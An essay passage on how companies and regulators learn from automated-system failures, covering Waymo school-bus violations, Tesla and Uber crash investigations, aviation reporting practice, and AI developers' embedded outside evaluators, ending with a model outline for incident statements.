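The NTSB opened its investigation in January. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* reports that Peña said he was confident Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, and that the company maintained its November update had "meaningfully improved" their behaviour. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than people.

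The raw number of violations doesn't show whether Waymo cars break the rule more often than other vehicles. Suppose the district's cameras record 6,000 violations in a year, 24 of them (0.4%) by Waymo cars. Waymo cars would be breaking the rule four times as often as the average vehicle if they make up 0.1% of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus, but less than half as often if they make up 1%. Waymo knows how often its cars meet stopped buses, and publishing that number would do much to resolve the argument.

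On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA said that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, particularly for Austin, where cameras on the buses record violations. It is weaker evidence for cities that rely on a witness with a phone, and schools were closed for part of the period.

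Waymo's vehicles committed further violations even after the company's admission, and Tesla changed its software despite its defence. The Austin violations are hard to blame on a claim that the system worked as designed, since Waymo made no such claim about the defect it recalled. Its reassurances may have carried a similar risk, because people also stop looking for a problem when they believe it is fixed.

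### Repairs that nobody hears about

Companies can reply that a press statement does not reliably show what their engineers are doing. Lawyers and press officers write for courts, customers and investors, while engineers have logs, test tracks and their own reasons to prevent another crash. A company might therefore deny a fault publicly while its engineers begin to repair it.

There is good evidence that companies correct failures they have not admitted. Tesla released its radar update while NHTSA was still investigating Brown's death. NHTSA's later letter about the recall listed Tesla updates that were not part of the recall but addressed problems the agency had raised, such as cars losing grip on wet roads. Waymo fixed its fleet before it announced a recall. Judging these companies only by their admissions would therefore underestimate how much they had changed.

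But a repair that a company keeps private helps only that company. The airline records suggest that other companies lose out as a result, since airlines became safer after other airlines' accidents as well as their own. Koopman similarly argues that even if Waymo solves its problem, an NTSB investigation can give other developers lessons that would otherwise remain secret. For example, a rival preparing to launch in another city needs to know that a rule about not blocking buses can override a rule about stopping for them.

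Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether a repair worked. Koopman counts two failed fixes at Waymo and asks how outsiders can trust the next announcement that the problem is solved. Some hazards also require people outside the company to act. A Tesla owner in 2018 could have avoided roads with crossing traffic, but only if he understood that the car might not brake for it.

Publishing a lesson does not guarantee that anyone will apply it. Koopman notes that the NTSB has rated several of NHTSA's responses to its recommendations unacceptable, some dating back to 2015. Still, outsiders can see who has ignored a published recommendation, which they cannot do with an internal memo.

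### What a fuller inquiry finds

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the car's safety operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and could not predict her path correctly. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid hard stops for false alarms, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while their own system was driving.

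Much of what Uber's self-driving test car did before it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was designed behaviour. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. They charged the car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An investigator looking only for a malfunction or someone to blame could have stopped at Vasquez's phone use and never examined the car's design.

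In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, reanalysed the public reports on the crash. He identified 24 sources of risk, which Richards and colleagues describe as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Uber's decision to put one operator in each car instead of two could count as organisational, and the one-second delay as technological. "Epistemic" risks concern what people know, such as whether managers knew how often operators looked away.

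Macrae's list shows how much an investigator can find after learning what the software did. Because it comes from one crash, it cannot show how much each source contributed, or whether companies that read it have fewer crashes. Macrae also depended on detailed public reports, which most AI incidents don't have.

#### Separating safety from blame

Aviation has the most developed way of producing such reports. Under international rules, the sole objective of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts can still assign blame separately.

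American pilots can also report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A pilot can therefore write, "I followed the procedure and nearly hit another aircraft." This conformance claim is useful because the people who write procedures can see which one to examine.

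The NTSB invites companies to take part in its investigations because they understand their own products, but it expects them not to release information about a crash on their own. In April 2018, after Tesla had publicly blamed Walter Huang for his fatal crash, the NTSB removed the company from its investigation for releasing details that the board had not yet verified. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. The company's public defence interfered with the inquiry, but the NTSB still finished its report.

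#### Assessors inside AI companies

AI developers have no equivalent of the NTSB, but two of them have begun giving outside evaluators access before failures occur. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

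OpenAI announced its own arrangement the next month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic compares its resident assessors to bank examiners. Bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot end the arrangement if it dislikes their questions. But examiners' reports on individual banks are usually confidential, whereas METR can publish. The right to publish may matter more for learning across the industry than the power to give orders, provided the redactions really are narrow. It would help if assessors reported how often companies removed material or delayed a report, and what kind of material they removed.

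Neither arrangement covers the schools, hospitals and welfare offices that use AI systems. An assessor at a developer's headquarters would probably not have noticed that a principal in Maryland could overlook a cancelled alert on her phone.

### What a useful statement contains

An organisation can say that its system worked as designed and still help others to learn if it also gives the specification, the evidence of whether the system met it, the hazard that the specification missed, and the change made as a result. Official responses to AI incidents are rare, and few contain all four. Waymo's recall notice comes close, though the law required it and its readers are mostly regulators.

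| Part of the statement | What Waymo reported | What outsiders still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Cars should stay stopped for a bus with active signals, and should also avoid blocking priority vehicles | How the software was supposed to choose between these aims before the fix |
| Evidence | 12 citations, no collisions, and the date of the first known case | How many stopped buses the cars had met |
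| Missed hazard | New prediction software made some cars judge that they were blocking the bus | Why tests before the release had not revealed this |
| Change | An update between 5 and 17 November gave priority to staying stopped | Test results, and a count of later violations |

A company whose system really did conform can use the same outline. After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla could have published something like this invented statement, which combines facts from the investigation with the change that the NTSB wanted:

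> Autosteer is for highways without cross-traffic. The car's data show that Autopilot was on, held 69 mph and did not brake for a lorry crossing its path. Not braking for crossing vehicles is a known limit of the design. This road had crossing traffic, but our software let the driver use Autopilot there. We will release an update that prevents this.

In this statement, the carmaker admits no malfunction, but it tells other owners which roads to avoid until the update arrives and other carmakers what to check. A lawyer would probably want to delete the third sentence, because the driver's family could quote it in court. Legislators could weaken that objection by barring prompt safety statements as evidence in damages suits, as US law already does with the NTSB's reports. Injured people would then lose this evidence, so the rule would be fair only if they could still obtain the underlying records.
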